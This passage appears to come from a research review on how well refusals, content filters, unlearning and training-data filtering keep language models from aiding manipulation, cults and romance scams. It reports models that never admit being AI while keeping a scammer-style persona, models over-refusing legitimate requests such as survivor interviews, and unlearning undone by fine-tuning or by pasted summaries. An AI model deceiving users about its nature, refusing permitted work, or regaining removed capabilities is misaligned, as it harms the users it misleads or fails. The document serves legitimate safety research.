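Most of these models were much more willing to promote a conspiracy theory than a violent crime. Cult doctrines and doubtful investments are probably closer to conspiracy theories, so the near-zero scores on extreme topics are weak evidence that the models would refuse to promote them.

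An instruction to be accurate also has limits as a safeguard. The person who sets up a chatbot usually writes its instructions, and a scammer would leave this one out. A developer would have to train the model to be accurate, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.2. A truthful model could not invent an investment's returns, but it could still gain a lonely person's trust by asking about their day and remembering the answer.

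Participants who were corrected right after the conversation came to believe the theory less than they had at the start, but victims of a real scam are rarely corrected that soon.

### Filters that check one message at a time

Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They could not ethically send victims' real conversations to outside services, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. The dialogues showed scammers seeking out victims and building trust, but not asking for money. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues for realism. For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats.

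If a filter flagged any message, the researchers counted the whole conversation as flagged.

| | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The filters flagged some romance-baiting dialogues, but always by mistake. One filter, for example, classified a friendly remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. Gressel and colleagues therefore put the true detection rate at zero.

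OpenAI's 18.8% may not indicate even partial success, because the dialogues are long. With about 280 messages in each, a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,300 would produce about the same figure without detecting any misuse.

The filters failed partly because their designers built them for other purposes. OpenAI's and Google's tools check mainly for abusive or toxic language, which few scams contain. Llama Guard has categories for crime and did well on the tax scams, which use threats and urgency. A romance-baiter spends weeks being kind, so there may be no single message that a filter should block.

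Another safeguard is for a model to admit that it is an AI when someone sincerely asks. Gressel and colleagues told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to keep up a human persona, using the instructions from their seven-day trial. They put each of five questions or challenges, some plain and some appealing to ethics, to each model 20 times. The models did not disclose that they were AIs in any of the 300 answers.

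The models put the instructions of whoever had set up the chatbot ahead of the interests of the person talking to it. Companies train models to stay in character partly for games and fiction, and a scammer's instructions may look much the same. But a sincere question from a worried user is a clear signal, and a developer could train a model to answer it truthfully regardless of its instructions. All three models are now old, and the test would be easy to repeat on current ones.

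Gressel and colleagues recommend software that examines whole conversations for signs such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. This would work better against a staged method, but scams are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 long conversations are scams, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would catch 90 scams and flag 999 innocent conversations, so only about one flag in 12 would be right.

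Detection would be even harder because senior staff handle the request for money, so a model used only for the earlier stages would never receive that request. A model used only to polish or translate messages would receive even less of the exchange.

### What too much refusal costs

A company could catch more misuse by making refusals and filters stricter, but people often ask about manipulation for good reasons. A survivor may want to understand how a group controlled her, and a teacher may want to warn a class about fraud. Readers used Lifton's book to talk recruits out of cults, which they could not have done if he had left out the methods.

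For clear-cut requests, stricter refusal can reduce harmful answers while blocking few harmless requests. Without extra instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.3% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website, harmful answers fell to 0.5% and refusals of harmless requests rose to 0.34%.

Refusal rates are much higher on tests designed to be difficult. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless requests, but 15.2% to 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer set. On a third set, a filter blocked 17.4% of prompts before Claude Opus 5 could answer, and the model refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model to refuse less would therefore affect only about a quarter of the prompts that went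 unanswered.

The best evidence about survivors comes from *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), which tested whether models could identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, often because they classified the accounts as too graphic. Explicit language and African American English, especially one racial slur, almost guaranteed a refusal. The models also often refused passages about race and sexual activity, although the interviews were partly about these subjects.

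People who have left abusive cults describe similar experiences, including violence and sexual exploitation, so models may well refuse to work with their accounts too. A refusal could upset someone who had finally decided to talk about what happened.

Members of a controlling group might want help breaking its rules, for example to contact relatives. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority. Models gave practical help in only 24.6% of 19,430 responses, and they refused 59.6% of the time even when the request posed no separate danger. They helped most often when the rule-maker had no legitimate authority, which should favour cult members, but the study included no cults.

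The evidence about novelists is a single example. A tester asked Anthropic's model for a scene involving a deceptive phone call about polling places, and the model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the story. Most novelists could manage with that, and so could many teachers, who can explain how a swindler builds trust without a complete set of messages to copy.

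Fraud investigators have a harder problem because they may need the exact wording that would most help a swindler. To train a detector, as Gressel and colleagues' work would require, an investigator needs hundreds of realistic scam conversations. GPT-4.1 wrote them, but a model with stricter safeguards might have refused. Nobody seems to have measured how often models refuse investigators or teachers who ask about these methods.

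Researchers could use matched requests to measure how well refusals target misuse. They could ask a model how a group isolates its members, adding in different versions that the user has left such a group, wants to start one or teaches about fraud. Ideally, the model would refuse only the would-be founder, but it usually cannot check what users say about themselves, and many would give no reason for asking. Developers may therefore do better to decide how much detail any user should get than to have the model guess who is asking.

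## Whether unlearning or filtering training data helps

Refusal leaves a model's knowledge in place, so developers can also try to remove that knowledge after training, through unlearning, or keep the model from learning it by filtering the relevant documents out of the training data. Researchers have tested both methods mainly on biology.

### Scrambling a topic

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the best-known unlearning methods, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with a test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The published version of the test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover facts close to the dangerous ones, so that the test does not itself teach anyone to build a weapon.

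RMU changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. It needs some text on the topic to forget and some on ordinary subjects, and it trains the model to reduce two losses, or penalties:

- The forget loss measures how far the activations on the dangerous text are from a fixed random vector. Reducing it replaces meaningful activations with large, meaningless ones that later layers struggle to use.
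- The retain loss measures how far the activations on the ordinary text have moved from those of the original model. Reducing it preserves everything else the model can do.

For each token t, the method averages these quantities:

forget loss = ‖new(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = ‖new(t) − old(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here new(t) and old(t) are the activations of the changed and original models, u is the random direction, c sets how large the scrambled activations become, and α sets how much preservation counts. For biology, the text to forget came from research papers and the ordinary text from Wikipedia.

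The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25% on the two dangerous subjects.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

General-knowledge scores, averaged over dozens of subjects, fell by two points at most. But Zephyr lost much of its accuracy in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the unlearned material. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

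### What further training brings back

Li and colleagues checked whether the knowledge was still inside the models. Simple classifiers trained on the activations recovered the answers only slightly more often than chance. With an earlier version of the method, an automated search for prompts that extract an answer had not succeeded after 2,500 steps, although it succeeded in fewer than 50 on the original model.

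They did not claim that unlearning protects against further training. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can run unlearning as the last step before release. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and this has turned out to be the method's main weakness. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred training steps, and often far fewer.

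In one experiment, they applied circuit breaking, a method that also scrambles activations on harmful text, and then trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The dangerous biology knowledge soon came back. The articles could not have taught it, so circuit breaking must have suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

A multiple-choice score cannot show whether unlearning removed knowledge or only suppressed it. A better check is to train the unlearned model and a model that never saw the material on that material, then compare how quickly they learn it. If the unlearned model learns much faster, it probably still had most of the knowledge.

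### Leaving the material out

O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to prevent models from learning the material at all. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on dangerous biology. The filter passed any training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of them.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and rejected those that scored above a threshold.

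The whole process used less than 1% as much computation as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the list of terms flagged.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology and did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. They also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training.

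This is modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. Material on recruitment and fraud is already in libraries and on websites, so that obstacle would hardly exist for those subjects.

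Filtering can also be more precise, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about 1/7,000 of the computation. To match a document-filtered model, it needed about 1/30. The effect grew with model size.

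They also found that restoring the model's medical ability took 13 times as much training text after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. So filtering whole documents is not always much more durable than unlearning, and the large advantage O'Brien and colleagues found may depend on the subject, the model or the unlearning method.

Developers already filter training data for some purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and "not safe for work" material before training, but leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

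### The nearest attempts

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to make a model unlearn the methods of persuasion, manipulation or fraud, or to filter them out of training data. Unlearning research tends to cover other subjects, such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and Harry Potter in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025). *Scam2Prompt* (2025) proposes using unlearning against scams, but only to stop models from including links to malicious websites during ordinary tasks.

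In the closest experiment, which concerns propaganda, Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tried to make four models stop presenting two political narratives as credible. One of these was that NATO's expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine. They collected each model's answers that supported the narrative and trained the model away from them. They then tested the models with direct questions, questions that attributed the narrative to commentators, requests to compare explanations, and abstract versions in which letters replaced the countries.

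The training had to stop at the right moment, because early on the models still repeated the narrative, and later they often produced repetitive or empty answers. Makovska and Fletcher scored each stage by multiplying the share of narrative answers it had eliminated by the square of the share of answers that were still usable. Suppose one version eliminates 80% of the narrative answers but makes 30% of its answers unusable, while another eliminates 60% and makes 5% unusable. The first scores 0.8 × 0.7² ≈ 0.39 and the second 0.6 × 0.95² ≈ 0.54, so the second is preferred.

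At the best stages, the models repeated the narratives less, sometimes even in response to indirect questions. But abstract questions could still lead them to name the real countries, so the association remained. A playbook, like a narrative, keeps its structure when the names change, so a model that no longer answered questions about the big con might still recognise the method in a story about A, B and a fake investment club.

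Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, targeted a behaviour instead of knowledge. They found questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally but falsely under pressure, such as instructions to agree with the user. They then trained the model to notice the pressure and answer honestly anyway. In two models, deception fell from 50–67% to under 3%. A simpler version, which trained the models to answer as if there were no pressure, also made them ignore harmless instructions and reveal secrets they had been told to keep.

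This method could make a chatbot less useful to a swindler who wants it to lie, but still able to explain the lie to a victim. It would not stop the chatbot from giving honest advice to a recruiter who then deceives other people. The change was also shallow, since ten steps of training on deceptive examples could restore most of the behaviour.

Developers could also try editing a model's internal representation of persuasion while it runs. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, computed a persuasion vector from 36 pairs of examples in which a model did or did not attempt to persuade. Adding the vector to a small model's activations did not reliably make it attempt persuasion more often. They did not test whether subtracting the vector would reduce persuasion, but their result gives little reason to expect that developers could do so by adjusting a single internal setting.

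Ordinary training had a much larger effect. Chang and colleagues trained the model on about 1,000 truthful arguments about harmless subjects. The rate at which it tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories, without being instructed to, rose from 23% to 59%. If harmless and harmful persuasion are linked this closely inside a model, developers may struggle to remove one without affecting the other.

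### Why persuasion is harder to take out

Dangerous biology is well suited to filtering because its vocabulary is specialised and appears in relatively few documents. Persuasion has no such vocabulary. A filter that searched for terms such as "milieu control" or "cooling the mark out" would mainly remove books and articles that explain these methods or warn people about them. It would miss a novel that shows a charming stranger slowly separating a widow from her family but never names the method. Filtering out every text that mentions trust, friendship or invitations would remove much of the training data.

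O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

Historical playbooks fall on both sides of this division. Lifton's eight criteria and the ten steps of the big con are precise facts, and filtering might prevent a model from recalling them. But adapting or combining methods requires an understanding of how people come to trust one another, why they keep promises and what makes them afraid to leave. A model can learn all of this from fiction, history, marketing and therapy, so a filtered model could score poorly on factual questions about cults and still write a good plan for starting one.

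Models also persuade without being asked. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of simulated everyday conversations, found more persuasion in models' replies than in human replies on Reddit about the same topics. Much of the models' persuasion was based on information, so an attempt to unlearn persuasion in general would affect ordinary advice, such as explaining why someone should see a doctor.

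Removing the knowledge could also make a model worse at protecting people. An account of isolation that helps an abuser plan also helps a victim's sister recognise what is happening. RMU damaged knowledge of introductory virology, and unlearning manipulation might similarly damage closely related subjects such as counselling, negotiation and fraud prevention. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls for more selective editing where different kinds of knowledge share internal representations, as harmful and harmless persuasion probably do.

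Models are already imperfect at recognising manipulation. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) reports scores between 65.2% and 89.7% for models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, with consistent weaknesses on content that undermines people's autonomy. Knowledge of manipulation seems to help a little. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), AI agents used websites designed to trick them, and telling the agents about such tricks made the tricks 12% less effective on average.

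Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but they struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. This suggests that a model trained without accounts of manipulation might recognize that a conversation is about recruitment but fail to distinguish a cult from an ordinary group such as a choir.

### Pasting the knowledge back in

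Even if removal succeeded, a user could still supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues asked their filtered models 1,000 biology questions, with and without a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well when they had the passage.

In an invented example, a model scores 60 out of 100 on a test of recombination before unlearning and 35 afterwards, which looks like 25 points of protection. A user then pastes in a ten-page summary of the main playbooks, and the score rises to 58, leaving 2 points of protection. If the score were the number of tasks passed out of 100, with different tasks each time, the standard error of that 2-point difference would be about seven points, so the remaining protection might be zero.

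Evaluators should also give the summary to the original model. If its score rose from 60 to 70, unlearning would still leave a user with the summary 12 points worse off, though that user would have nearly what the original model offered without it. Reporting only the 35 would leave out both comparisons.

Pasting a summary of the removed material into the prompt would probably work better for persuasion than for biology. Someone who pastes in a laboratory method still needs equipment and practical skill, while a description of the big con is easy to follow and uses ideas the model already has. The model would also still be able to combine methods, because models can learn to do this from harmless material. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score on their test might lack the reasoning to turn the facts into the steps needed for a weapon. After unlearning, a model might instead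 have the reasoning but lack the facts, which a pasted summary would supply.

Developers could also try to stop a model from using pasted material. Circuit breaking did this for biology, but no model in the study resisted further training combined with a supplied passage. Doing the same for persuasion would stop the model from helping a student understand a chapter of Lifton.

### Whether extra effort deters misuse

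The best argument for removal is that many people would not bother to look for a summary. Someone who vaguely wants to start a profitable spiritual group may not have heard of Lifton or Maurer, and may give up if the model offers only bland advice. Criminal syndicates would lose little, since they already have tested scripts.

Suppose, in the same example, that 1,000 people ask the unlearned model for a harmful plan, and 50 of them first find and paste in a summary. The average score is 0.95 × 35 + 0.05 × 58 ≈ 36, far below the original 60. If 900 of them use a summary, the average is about 56. The value of unlearning therefore depends on how determined people seeking harmful plans are, which nobody has measured. The average can also understate the danger if a few determined people do most of the harm.

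Another advantage of unlearning over refusal is that it does not depend on judging the user's intent. A recruiter who claimed to be writing a novel would get the same weak plan as one who admitted the truth, and so would a real novelist.

Web search could remove much of the deterrent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of AI safety research, warns that a model trained without a capability may still acquire it through online retrieval. If a chatbot looks up Lifton's criteria itself, the user doesn't have to make any extra effort. O'Brien and colleagues reply that in such cases the model adds little, since people could do the search themselves. That argument is fair for isolated facts but weaker for recombination, where the model's main contribution would be to join the facts into a plan after finding them.

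A company could limit the harm to legitimate users by keeping two versions of a model. Li and colleagues propose giving the public the unlearned version and approved users, such as security researchers, the full one. This might suit fraud investigators, whose employers can vouch for them. But someone who has just left a controlling group has no such credentials, and may not want to tell a company why she is asking.
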